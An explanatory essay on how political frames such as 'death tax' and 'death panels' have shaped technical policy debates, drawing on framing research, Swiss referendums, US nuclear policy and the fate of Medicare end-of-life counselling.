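# How misleading political frames have derailed technical policy debates, and what AI policy can learn

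## What is a political frame, and when is it misleading?

A political frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations count for more than others. For example, one councillor might describe a proposed shelter as emergency housing and another might call it a burden on the neighbourhood, and both descriptions may be accurate. A framing effect is the difference in opinion or behaviour between people who encountered a frame and people who did not.

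Frames matter in technical policy because few voters or legislators read the proposals they take positions on, so a short phrase often stands in for the text. Commentators have blamed such phrases for the defeat of sensible measures, most famously after opponents of the 2009 US health bill claimed that its end-of-life counselling provision would create "death panels". They have made similar complaints about debates over labelling genetically modified food, siting nuclear waste and, more recently, laws on artificial intelligence. Some of these complaints are better founded than others. Judging them requires a clear idea of what a frame is, what makes one misleading, and what it would mean for a frame to have decided the outcome.

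### Same facts in other words, and other facts

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs to fight it. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A. Another 155 students read about the same disease, but with the results described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. These programs have the same outcomes as A and B, but only 22% of the second group chose C, the certain outcome.

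Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 looks better than 400 certain deaths. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

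Political scientists call this equivalence framing, since the two versions are logically equivalent. Most political argument instead uses emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses one aspect of an issue and leaves others out, so audiences who hear different frames come away with different information. The standard definition of emphasis framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which says that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Salience is how much attention and importance people give something. In Entman's account, a full frame contains a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. In the "cold war" frame of American news, for example, a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their aggression was wrong, and US support for the other side was the remedy.

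The distinction affects how harshly to judge the audience. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C has contradicted themselves. But in an example from Druckman (2001), people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Both considerations are real, so a person who gives more weight to the one just mentioned may be suggestible but has made no logical error.

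Agenda-setting, a related idea, is the process by which some issues, and some aspects of them, get the attention of the press, the public and lawmakers. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first well-known test of it in a 1972 article on the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the news. The two sets of priorities were highly correlated, according to *Agenda Setting Theory*, a Montgomery College textbook chapter. That correlation alone does not prove that the news shaped the voters' priorities. Agenda-setting has also come to overlap with framing. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe a field that began with the prominence of issues and moved on to the prominence of their attributes, which is close to what Entman means by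 a frame.

### Why everybody frames

Even honest people cannot avoid framing. A health official describing the disease programmes has to say how many people live or how many die, and even one who gives both numbers must put one first. Describing a bill of any length means leaving out far more. Entman points out that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, and that politicians who want support have to compete over frames with each other and with journalists. A legislator who does not describe a bill in a few memorable words leaves its opponents to do so.

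There is also no public opinion independent of framing. Entman imagines an issue that wins 40%, 50% or 60% approval depending on which of three frames a pollster uses. Identifying the public's "real" view would require everyone to agree on which frame was the most accurate and complete, which is what the opposing sides dispute. Druckman quotes the political scientist John Zaller's remark that people discuss framing by elites in "conspiratorial tones", as if it would not occur in a healthy democracy.

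So using a frame, even a vivid or emotional one, is not evidence of bad faith.

### Two tests

A frame is misleading when it leads a reasonable listener to a factual belief that the proposal's text or the evidence does not support. An analyst can apply this definition by asking three questions.

1. What factual belief does a reasonable listener take from the frame? The listener in question is neither an expert nor someone determined to hear the worst. Surveys can help, since people's actual beliefs are often not the ones that critics assume.
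2. Do the text and the evidence support that belief? For a claim about what a bill requires, this means reading the bill. Forecasts are harder. Nobody can check a prediction against the facts in advance, but it is possible to check whether the speaker conveyed more certainty than the evidence allows.
3. Would correcting the belief change the listener's judgement of the proposal? If people would oppose a measure just as firmly once they had the facts, the frame misled them about something that did not matter to their decision.

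We left the speaker's motive off this list because sincere people often spread misleading frames and cynical people sometimes spread accurate ones.

Whether a frame derailed a proposal is a separate question, and answering yes requires two findings: that the fate of the provision changed, and that the frame explains the change better than organised interests, vote counts, cost or real defects in the proposal do. When both findings hold, the case is an override, meaning that a frame, and not the technical merits, decided whether a provision was kept, changed or dropped. The second finding is much harder to establish. A bill that was ten votes short before anyone coined a slogan against it did not fail because of the slogan, and legislators who dislike a measure for other reasons will readily use a popular phrase against it. Useful evidence includes timing, the fate of similar provisions to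 which the frame was not applied, and experiments on how much, if at all, the frame changes opinion.

A frame can fail either test and pass the other. The American "death tax" shows how.

### The "death tax"

The US federal government taxes large estates when their owners die. Opponents of this estate tax renamed it the "death tax", and the pollster Frank Luntz later took some of the credit. The Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!* quotes a 2004 remark in which Luntz said the public wouldn't support repealing an "estate tax" because "estate" sounds wealthy. He said 75% of Americans supported repeal once the tax was called a death tax.

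A reasonable listener could take "death tax" to mean a tax on everybody, because everybody dies. Luntz himself explained it as "you're taxed at death", which makes the listener the taxpayer. In a 2003 survey, 49% of Americans said that most families have to pay the tax, and only 31% knew that few do, according to Krupnikov, Levine and Lupia (2006), in *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal*. They warn that such surveys overstate ignorance because respondents do not try very hard: promising a dollar for a right answer raised the number of correct responses by more than 30%. The survey also does not show that the phrase caused the mistake, which people might have made whatever the tax was called.

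The belief that most families pay the estate tax is wrong by a very wide margin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Estate and Gift Tax* (2025), the tax applied to 2.1% of people who died in 2001 and 0.07% of those who died in 2019, or 2,129 estates. From 2026 the first $15 million of an estate is exempt. Opponents of the tax often invoke farmers, but the Agriculture Department expected about 89 farm operators' estates to owe anything in 2023. The phrase "death tax" can be defended as literal, because death triggers the tax, and some critics object to exactly that.

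The third question has drawn the most research, and the results do not fully agree. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, gave about half of some 4,000 online respondents information on inequality and taxes, including a slide explaining that only the largest 0.1% of estates pay. Without the information, 17% wanted a higher estate tax. With it, support was 36 percentage points higher, and the effect had barely faded a month later. However, the sample was younger and more liberal than the country, and the slide also praised the tax for favouring mobility between generations. A version with only the facts raised support by half, while the original more than doubled it. Sides (2016), in *Stories or Science?*, also found in two survey experiments that correct information increased support for the tax, mostly among lower-income conservatives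 and Republicans.

However, among people who already knew that few families pay the estate tax, Krupnikov and colleagues found that about half of Democrats and 84% of Republicans still favoured repeal. Their data are correlational, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments of what a correction would do, but better evidence of how many people oppose the tax even though they know few families pay it. Together, the studies suggest that a great many people would have opposed the tax regardless, but that the false belief mattered to a sizeable minority, which is enough to call "death tax" a misleading frame.

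The phrase "death tax" explains little of what happened to the estate tax. In 2001 Congress voted to phase the tax out, and it lapsed for 2010. Later that year Congress brought it back with a $5 million exemption, which laws in 2017 and 2025 raised much further. In 2002 the National Election Studies, an academic survey, asked randomly chosen halves of its sample about repeal under one name or the other. Repeal of the "death tax" drew 75% support, the figure Luntz had boasted of, and repeal of the "estate tax" drew 72%, according to Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008). The same post cites a 1935 *Fortune* poll, taken during the Depression, in which 52% of respondents wanted no limit on what a person could inherit. Jonathan Westfall of Delta State University and a co-author, who polled more than a thousand Americans, wrote in HuffPost that the name significantly changes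 how people view the tax. That is a reason not to put the effect at zero, but a three-point difference in a national experiment is weak evidence that the name caused the repeal.

Other explanations do better. The phase-out passed as part of a large package of tax cuts. The political scientist Larry Bartels found in The American Prospect in 2004 that people who thought their own taxes were too high were much more likely to favour repeal, although hardly any of them would ever owe estate tax. In *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax*, Birney, Graetz and Shapiro (2006) give framing a larger role, but they mean something broader than a name. Repeal seemed to have overwhelming support when pollsters presented the tax as a question of fairness, but majorities preferred to reform the tax and keep it when pollsters presented it as a question of priorities. Interest groups then used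 the polls strategically. Birney and colleagues attribute the fairness result partly to mistaken self-interest and partly to sincere principle, and only the mistaken part could count towards an override.

The phrase "death tax" was misleading, but there is no good case that it decided what happened to the tax, and the later history also supports this conclusion. In 2017 the slogan was as familiar as ever, yet the House proposed full repeal and the final law only doubled the exemption. Congress raised the exemption in 2025 even though YouGov's *Policy Support* survey, which described the policy as raising the value of an estate exempt from tax, found 25% in favour, 37% against and the rest unsure.

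### False claims, misleading frames and unwelcome ones

People who lose a policy argument tend to describe everything said against them as misinformation, which runs together things that need different replies.

The claim "most families pay the estate tax" is false, as tax data show. The term "death tax" is a true but misleading frame because it encourages the same belief without stating it. The words themselves are defensible, so a fact-checker who tests only their literal meaning will let the term pass.

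Supporters of the tax can mislead in the same way. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favours a stronger estate tax, reports in *The Federal Estate Tax* that fewer than 1 in 1,000 estates pay it. That is accurate under current law, but a campaigner who quoted it to argue for restoring the 2001 rules would mislead listeners about how many estates the proposal would tax. Rouse, in *Who Would Be Affected By A Decrease In The Estate Tax Exemption?*, estimates that the 2001 exemption, adjusted for inflation, would raise the number of taxed estates from 3,900 to almost 100,000, which is roughly 3 for every 100 deaths.

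Some frames are only partly right. Opponents of the estate tax often argue that it falls on money the government has already taxed once. That is true of savings from wages, but not of gains on assets the owner held until death, because those gains are never subject to income tax. The Congressional Research Service puts such gains at about 44% of the value of estates large enough to file a return, and at up to 55% for the very largest. The argument is therefore most misleading for the largest estates, which pay the most tax.

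Some frames are fair even though experts dislike them. Verasight's *Many Americans see inheritance taxes as a violation of property rights* (2025) reports that in a September 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans, 50% agreed that an inheritance tax infringes property rights and 19% disagreed. An economist may find that view unhelpful, or think it gives too little weight to inequality. But it contains no mistake about who pays or how much, and better statistics will not refute it. Anyone who wants to change these people's minds has to argue about what people are entitled to keep and pass on.

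## How much can a frame change, in opinion and in law?

A single frame usually moves public opinion by a modest amount, and by less when people also hear the other side. The name "death tax" added three percentage points to support for repeal in a national survey, which is closer to the typical result than the 50-point reversal in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. But a frame can change a law without persuading most of the public. It may only need to change which body makes the decision, or lead a few legislators to expect trouble.

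### How a frame changes an opinion

Political psychologists often treat an attitude as a weighted sum, a model they took from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. A person thinking about a proposal has several considerations in mind. Each has a value (v), meaning how good or bad the proposal looks on that point, and a weight (w), meaning how much that point counts. The weights add up to 1, and the attitude is

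attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

One councillor calls the proposed shelter emergency housing, and another calls it a burden on the neighbourhood. Suppose a resident rates the shelter +4 for housing people and −3 for its effect on the street, and gives housing somewhat more weight than the street. The table shows the resident's attitude at the start, after hearing the "burden" frame, and after hearing a false rumour that the council will close the local school to make room.

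| Consideration | Value | Weight at the start | Weight after the "burden" frame | Weight after the false rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses people in need | +4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Disrupts the street | −3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Closes the school | −5 | none | none | 0.40 |
| **Attitude** | | **+1.2** | **−0.9** | **−1.3** |

The "burden" frame turns a supporter into an opponent without changing what the resident believes about the shelter. Only the weights move. The rumour works differently, because it adds a consideration that was not there before and takes weight away from the others. (A false claim can also change an existing value, for example by exaggerating the noise.)

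If the resident accepts that the school will stay open, the third row disappears and the attitude should return to +1.2. A correction can't undo the "burden" frame in the same way, because the resident has made no factual mistake.

Misleading frames such as "death tax" often both change how much weight people give to different considerations and add a false belief. Experiments that compare two news stories or speeches can also mix these effects, because the versions often differ in their facts as well as their emphasis. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus raised this objection in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, and concluded that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If they are right, the most worrying frames are those that add a new belief.

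Dennis Chong and James Druckman, the political scientists behind much of the research on competing frames, say that a frame can change the weight a person gives a consideration only if the consideration is available, accessible and applicable. A consideration is available if the person already has it in memory and understands it. A warning that a bill breaches the "commerce clause" has no effect on someone who has never heard of the clause. A consideration is accessible if it comes to mind when the person is forming an opinion, which is more likely if they have heard about it recently or often. It is applicable if the person thinks it is a good reason for or against the particular proposal.

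People do not always check whether a frame applies. They may rely on whatever comes to mind, especially if they know or care little about the issue. Chong and Druckman argue that people check more carefully when they are motivated to, or when they hear opposing frames and have to choose between them.

### What happens when frames compete

In most early framing experiments, each participant saw one frame and nothing from the other side. Chong and Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) tried to address this limitation. It asked adults and college students about a proposal to limit urban sprawl and an extremist group's request to hold a rally.

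Chong and Druckman first had a separate group of people rate how persuasive various arguments were, and used the ratings to sort the frames into strong and weak. For the sprawl proposal, the strong frame in favour was that it would preserve open space, and the strong frame against was its economic cost, including higher housing prices. The weak frames were that compact development builds community and that ordinary voters are not competent to decide such a complicated issue. For the rally, free speech was a strong frame for allowing it and public safety was a strong frame against. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to read no frame, a single frame, or a mixture that varied in strength, direction and repetition.

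Strong frames moved opinion, weak ones mostly did not, and repetition made little difference overall. When participants read two opposing strong frames, their opinions ended up near those of people who had read neither. A strong frame also outweighed a weak one, even if participants read the weak one more often. In some conditions, adding the weak frame pushed people further towards the strong frame's side than the strong frame did alone.

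This is encouraging for anyone who fears that the side with the most advertising always wins. But everyone in the experiment read the material they were given. Outside the laboratory, repetition helps determine whether people encounter a frame at all, so a campaign with more money still has an advantage. Also, "strong" here means persuasive, and people can find an argument persuasive because it appeals to a prejudice or rests on a false belief. Chong and Druckman warn against equating strong frames with good arguments. Their ratings also don't explain why some frames are strong, so they are of limited help in predicting which new slogan will catch on.

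The timing of opposing messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman ran two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, the 2001 US anti-terrorism law, and one on urban growth. Participants read opposing messages either together or separated by days or weeks. Again, messages read together neutralised each other. When there was a gap, most people sided with the message they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who formed a judgement as they read held more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first.

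The effects of two campaigns with equally strong arguments may not cancel out. A frame that appears just before a vote can have an effect it would not have had a month earlier, alongside a reply. But the effect may be gone a few weeks after the vote, so a late frame is more dangerous in a referendum than in a legislative process that takes two years.

### How large the effects are

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) provides the broadest estimate, combining the results of 138 experiments on political framing. The effects were medium-sized on attitudes and emotions, but small in the more realistic experiments where frames competed, and negligible on behaviour.

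These effects were measured with Cohen's d, which is the average answer in the group that saw the frame minus the average in the group that did not, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers are spread). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was about 0.18 for attitudes when a rival frame was present, and about 0.11 for behaviour.

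These effect sizes are easier to judge as shares of the public. If attitudes to a bill follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a frame with a d of 0.5 would raise support from 50% to 69%, and one with a d of 0.18 would raise it to 57%. Seven points would decide many referendums, so a statistically small effect can matter a great deal politically.

But a typical slogan may shift opinion by less than seven points. Most framing experiments measure opinion soon after people have read the frame, when its effect is probably largest. Journals are also less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, which tends to inflate averages of this kind.

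The importance of the effect on behaviour also depends on the question. Amsalem and Zoizner asked how easily elites can manipulate citizens, and for that purpose it is reasonable to call a d of 0.11 negligible. The effect could matter more to a representative's office, because few people take any political action over a bill. If 5% of a district would have phoned their representative anyway, a d of 0.11 would raise that to a little over 6%, and the office would get about a quarter more calls.

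Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens seem more competent than some scholars have supposed. That may be true, but resistance to framing is not good evidence of competence by itself. People can resist a frame because they understand the issue or because they no longer listen to the other side.

### Two Swiss votes

Switzerland is a good place to look for framing effects outside the laboratory, because its voters decide many laws directly. In November 2010 they voted on the "deportation initiative", a proposal to deport foreign residents automatically if they committed certain crimes. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, which had proposed it, presented it as a matter of public safety, while the Social Democrats, who opposed it, presented it as a matter of human rights. The initiative passed with 53% of the vote.

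*Reality Bites* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 914 registered voters by telephone in the week before the vote. Some heard either the public safety frame or the human rights frame. Others heard only which party supported or opposed the initiative, an elite cue that people can use instead of studying the proposal. Others heard both a frame and a cue, and a control group heard neither. The interviewers then asked voters how strongly they supported the initiative and how they meant to vote.

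The messages barely changed average support. It was 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 in the control group, and none of the six messages shifted average support by more than about 0.3 points. Bechtel and colleagues take this as a sign that framing has limited effect when an issue is prominent and hotly contested.

The study rules out large effects, but it was too small to distinguish the average effect in the meta-analysis, a d of 0.18, from zero. Judging by the spread of answers in the control group, an effect of that size would have been about 0.6 of a point on the 10-point scale, and each of the study's estimates has a margin of error of about one point.

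It also measured the effect of hearing a frame once more, after a long and expensive campaign had already exposed most voters to it. The frames might have changed many minds in October, leaving nobody to persuade by late November. Bechtel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they lean towards the explanation that voters' beliefs were stable all along. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, so it cannot show whether the campaign's frames decided the vote.

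Bechtel and colleagues also report that partisans moved towards their own party's position whichever side's message they heard. People who identified with the Social Democrats became less favourable to the initiative after each of the six messages, including those in favour of it. After the human rights frame, they were 19 percentage points less likely to intend to vote yes. If messages on both sides simply remind people which party they support, then more campaigning polarises voters further and persuades few of them.

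That idea is plausible, but the evidence for it here is thin. Only the human rights frame had a statistically significant effect on Social Democrats, and no message had a significant effect on supporters of the People's Party. The consistent direction of the results is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all six groups were compared with the same control group. That group probably included only about 50 Social Democrats. If they happened to like the initiative more than most Social Democrats did, all six messages would appear to have reduced support.

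An earlier Swiss vote suggests the opposite. In *Framing Effects in Political Decision Making*, Bütler and Maréchal (2007) studied a ballot with two virtually identical initiatives to lower the retirement age. Parties, interest groups and the government made the same recommendation on both, yet approval differed by nearly seven percentage points. Bütler and Maréchal attribute most of the gap to what the titles emphasised. The title of the more popular initiative promised a flexible retirement age for women and men, while the other title opposed a higher retirement age for women.

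The two studies are compatible. Every voter saw the titles when deciding, and elite cues could not help anyone tell the initiatives apart. Voters on the deportation initiative, by contrast, had strong opinions, clear party positions to follow and months of argument to draw on. A frame probably has the most influence when people have little other information, which is often the case for a technical provision that nobody outside a committee has heard of.

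Seven points is an unusually large effect for a few words on a ballot paper, but voters still rejected both retirement initiatives, so the law did not change.

### How law can change when opinion hardly does

The evidence so far suggests that frames seldom persuade enough of the public to decide a vote unless it is close. But legislators, rather than the public, vote on most laws, and a frame can affect them too.

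In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe one way this happens. They wanted to explain why US policy on many issues barely changes for decades and then changes very quickly. Their explanation depends on the policy image and the venue. The policy image is the public's shared understanding of a policy, which combines facts and emotional tone. The venue is the body that makes the decision, such as a legislature, an agency, a court or a referendum electorate.

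During the quiet periods, a small group of specialists often controls an issue, helped by an image that gives outsiders no reason to interfere. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. If the image deteriorates, politicians, judges and campaigners who had ignored the issue take an interest and try to move decisions to a venue where they have more influence. Hearings and lawsuits there attract more critical coverage, which damages the image further and draws in more people. Because of this feedback, a policy that seemed immovable can collapse within a few years.

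Civilian nuclear power is their best-known example. After the Second World War, Congress gave control of it to a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and to the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the industry as well as regulating it. Press coverage in the 1950s was mostly enthusiastic. In 1954 the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". That forecast was itself a misleading frame, because nobody had the evidence to make it with confidence.

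Baumgartner and Jones tracked the tone of magazine articles and the number of congressional hearings over several decades. During the 1960s, some of the government's experts began to question reactor safety. Coverage grew more critical, and other congressional committees started holding hearings. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to take environmental effects seriously when licensing reactors. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission and give its regulatory work to a new agency, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978 and eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1974.

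The orders had stopped before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for this collapse.

Majority opinion does not explain it well either. In 1976, voters in seven states rejected ballot measures to restrict nuclear power. One was California, where the measure lost by about two to one. Yet earlier in the month of the vote, California's legislature had passed its own law blocking new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

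It is harder to say how much of the decline the change of image caused. Reactors were costing far more than utilities had expected, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. A utility that did not need another power station had good reason to cancel one regardless of press coverage. The causes are also hard to separate, because some of the extra cost came from delays and new safety rules, which critics had fought for. France faced the same oil crisis and had its own anti-nuclear movement, but it kept decisions within the national government and the state-owned electricity company, and it built dozens of reactors. That fits the argument about venues, although France also had much less coal, oil and gas to fall back on.

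This example shows that policy can change drastically when new people start making the decisions, even if few voters have changed their minds. It does not show that a misleading frame derailed nuclear power. Many of the safety concerns were legitimate, and a policy image that gets worse because people have learned something is not an override.

### Fear of blame

A frame can also influence legislators whose own views don't change. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters, like Tversky and Kahneman's participants, are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver described several strategies for avoiding blame, including keeping awkward issues off the agenda, passing the decision to somebody else, finding a scapegoat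 and abandoning an unpopular position before it becomes a liability.

Suppose 60% of voters in a district mildly approve of a provision, but none of them will choose a candidate because of it. An opponent then finds a frightening phrase that turns 3% of the electorate against any candidate who supports the provision. A poll would still show that the provision was popular. But the representative would gain no votes by keeping it and could lose 3%, so the safe choice is to drop it. Dropping it is easiest when it is a small part of a large bill, because the representative can still claim credit for the rest.

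The phrase could affect legislation without reaching those voters. Another political scientist, R. Douglas Arnold, argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators try to anticipate the opinions voters might form if a future challenger stirred them up. Legislators could therefore drop a provision because they fear that a challenger might attack it in an advertisement.

Legislators may also misjudge what their constituents think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of American state politicians and reported in 2018 that the politicians thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were. One likely reason is that conservative constituents contacted them more. If politicians judge opinion partly by who contacts them, a frame that produces a quarter more phone calls could make them think public opinion has changed when it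 hardly has.

Weaver's theory makes sense of a lot of political behaviour, but it is too easy to apply after the fact. Fear of blame can explain almost any dropped provision, including one the sponsor never much cared about and was happy to trade away. The explanation is more convincing when records from the time show legislators worrying about the frame.

### How often issues are reframed

Most of these examples are famous because something dramatic happened. Anyone who studies only famous cases will overestimate how often framing matters, so it helps to look at a sample of ordinary ones.

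Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three other political scientists later followed 98 issues from 1999 to 2002 for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found the issues by choosing lobbyists at random from federal disclosure records and asking each about one they had recently worked on. They then discussed these issues with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Many of the lobbyists were trying hard to change how people saw their issue, but only a handful of the 98 were reframed. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten.

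The researchers attribute this to the community of specialists that already surrounds most issues in Washington. These people know the existing arguments well and don't forget them when they hear a new slogan. The other side also replies to any attempt to redefine an issue. A lobbyist usually has little hope of getting the attention of everyone involved, let alone changing how they all think.

Baumgartner co-wrote both books, yet this finding seems to contradict the nuclear story. Much of the difference comes from the length of time involved. If each issue had a 4% chance of being reframed in any four-year period, about a third of issues would be reframed at least once in 40 years. Someone who follows one policy for decades therefore has a fair chance of seeing it reframed, but a lobbyist working on a bill this year probably won't.

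The study counted an issue as reframed only if the terms of the whole debate changed. A hostile phrase could frighten legislators into deleting one clause while specialists went on discussing the issue as before, and the study would not count that as reframing. The low number is therefore strong evidence that clever wording does not routinely transform policy debates, but weaker evidence that it never gets a vulnerable clause deleted.

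Even so, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a frame decided a bill's fate. Most proposals are never adopted, with or without a slogan against them, so a bill's failure after a memorable slogan is not evidence that the slogan defeated it.

The relevant evidence depends on how the frame is supposed to have worked. If it worked by persuading the public, opinion should have moved before the decision, and moved most among people who encountered the frame. If it worked by changing the venue, the decision should have moved to a court, committee or electorate that was less friendly to the proposal. If it worked by making legislators fear blame, polls may show little change, and the better evidence will be in what legislators said and which clauses they removed. For example, the political scientist Daniel Hopkins found that elite rhetoric had a real but limited influence on public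 opinion in the 2009–10 health care debate, yet legislators still dropped the end-of-life counselling provision from the bill.

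## What did the "death panel" charge do to end-of-life counselling?

The counselling provision was section 1233 of H.R. 3200, the health bill that House Democrats introduced in July 2009. It would have let Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pay doctors for advance care planning, in which they discuss what treatment a patient would want if they became too ill to decide. Doctors could already have these conversations, but Medicare did not pay separately for the hour or so that a thorough one takes.

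Federal support for end-of-life planning had caused little trouble before the summer of 2009. In 2008 Congress added it to the first checkup that Medicare offers new patients, in a law that both parties supported, according to KFF Health News' *Administration Reverses Federal Rule On End-Of-Life Planning*. In April 2009 three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored a bill to pay for planning conversations. Perry's *A Missed Opportunity* (2010) traces the main parts of section 1233 to that bill.

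### What the bill said and what its opponents said

KFF Health News' *What The House Health Bill Says About End-Of-Life Care* reprints the provision, which listed what a doctor had to explain to be paid. The list included living wills, the role of a health care proxy (someone who decides on the patient's behalf), hospice care and orders about life-sustaining treatment. The provision did not require patients to have the conversation.

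On July 16 Betsy McCaughey, a former lieutenant governor of New York, described the section very differently on a radio show. The table compares the bill with her words, which Nyhan (2010) transcribes in *Why the "Death Panel" Myth Wouldn't Die*.

| Subject | Section 1233 | McCaughey |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Congress would "absolutely require" it |
| Five years | Medicare would not normally pay again within five years | Patients would have a session every five years |
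| Serious illness | Medicare would pay for another conversation sooner | Patients "have to go through that session again" |
| Content | An explanation of the options | Instruction in "how to end their life sooner" |

McCaughey had plainly looked at the bill, since each of her claims corresponds to something in it. But she presented a limit on payments for consultations as a schedule that patients had to follow. The bill did say that a consultation "shall include" certain topics, which a hurried reader might take as an order to the patient.

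Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, went further in a Facebook post on August 7. She wrote that her parents and her baby with Down syndrome would have to stand in front of "Obama's 'death panel'", where bureaucrats would judge their "level of productivity in society" and decide whether they were worthy of care. The passage is about rationing and doesn't mention counselling. When critics challenged her, Palin cited section 1233 and academic articles by Ezekiel Emanuel, an adviser to Obama.

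The "death panel" charge was false as well as misleading, because no version of the health bill created a panel to judge individual patients. The term "death tax" at least refers to a real tax that death triggers.

### Dropped, restored, withdrawn and finally paid for

Prominent Republicans took up McCaughey's version within days. John Boehner, their leader in the House, warned on July 23 of "government-encouraged euthanasia". On August 12 Senator Charles Grassley told a town hall in Iowa that people were right to fear a government programme that would "pull the plug on grandma", a suggestion he later retracted.

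Grassley was also the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, which was trying to negotiate a bipartisan health bill. The day after the Iowa meeting, and six days after Palin's post, he announced that the committee had dropped end-of-life provisions because people might misinterpret them or implement them incorrectly.

The House kept an amended version of the counselling provision in the bill it passed on November 7. *Avoiding a "Death Panel" Redux* (Piemonte and Hermer, 2013) points this out, although Perry writes that the provision had gone from the legislation by mid-October. The Senate passed its own bill in December without the provision. Democrats then lost the Senate seat that had let them overcome a filibuster, so the House approved the Senate's bill unchanged, and that bill became the 2010 Affordable Care Act. A follow-up bill changed parts of the Act but did not restore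 the counselling payment.

The Obama administration tried again by regulation. The Act had created a free annual checkup for Medicare patients, and in November 2010 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, added voluntary advance care planning to what the checkup could include. This was more modest than section 1233, which would have paid for separate sessions, as PBS's *Government regulation prompts new look at death panel debate* explains. The New York Times drew attention to the change on Christmas Day, and it took effect on January 1. On January 5 the White House announced that it was withdrawing the change.

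Officials gave a procedural reason for the reversal. According to American Medical News (2011), CMS had invited public comment on a draft rule that did not include the language, then added it because health care providers and others asked for it. In *CMS reverses plans for advance care planning*, a hospice advocate named Radulovic said the White House was afraid of a second uproar over death panels. The Associated Press (2011) noted that the new Republican majority in the House was due to vote the following week on repealing the whole Act.

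The procedural complaint was reasonable, but CMS could have answered it by including the same language in its next draft rule. Instead it waited until 2015 to propose paying for the conversations. That delay makes Radulovic's explanation more convincing than the official one.

Medicare began paying for end-of-life counselling in January 2016, at about $86 for up to 30 minutes. The payment took effect without an uproar, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. By then, CMS had consulted the public properly, opponents had no major health bill to defeat, and CMS had set no rules about what doctors had to discuss. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most.

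Federal data show that nearly 575,000 people, about 1% of everyone on Medicare, had a paid conversation about end-of-life care in 2016. The number rose in the following years, but only a small minority of patients had one. Senators from both parties are still trying to increase use. Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Susan Collins reintroduced a bill to widen access in September 2025, according to LeadingAge's *Senate bill expands advance care planning access* (2025). In December a Republican and a Democrat introduced the *Medicare Advance Planning for Care Act* (2025), which would encourage patients to write advance directives.

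Section 1233 would have taken effect on January 1, 2011, so the payment arrived five years late. The low uptake suggests the delay did less harm than the provision's supporters feared. Piemonte and Hermer describe obstacles that a fee does not remove. Many doctors have had little training in these conversations and find them upsetting, and patients and doctors often wait for each other to begin.

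### How many people believed it

A week after Palin's post, the Pew Research Center found that 86% of Americans had heard the claim about death panels and that 30% believed it, including 47% of Republicans. Nyhan reports the 30% as a share of those who had heard the claim, which would make it about 26% of all Americans, though many accounts treat it as a share of the whole public. Another 20% of those who had heard the claim did not know whether it was true.

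In a September CNN poll, 41% said that elderly or seriously ill patients would die because "government panels" would prevent them from getting treatment. Nyhan found that Republicans who thought they knew a lot about the plan were more likely to believe this than Republicans who said they knew little. Among Democrats the pattern was reversed. Inattention alone therefore doesn't account for the belief, which helps to explain why Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel had only mixed success when they tested a correction.

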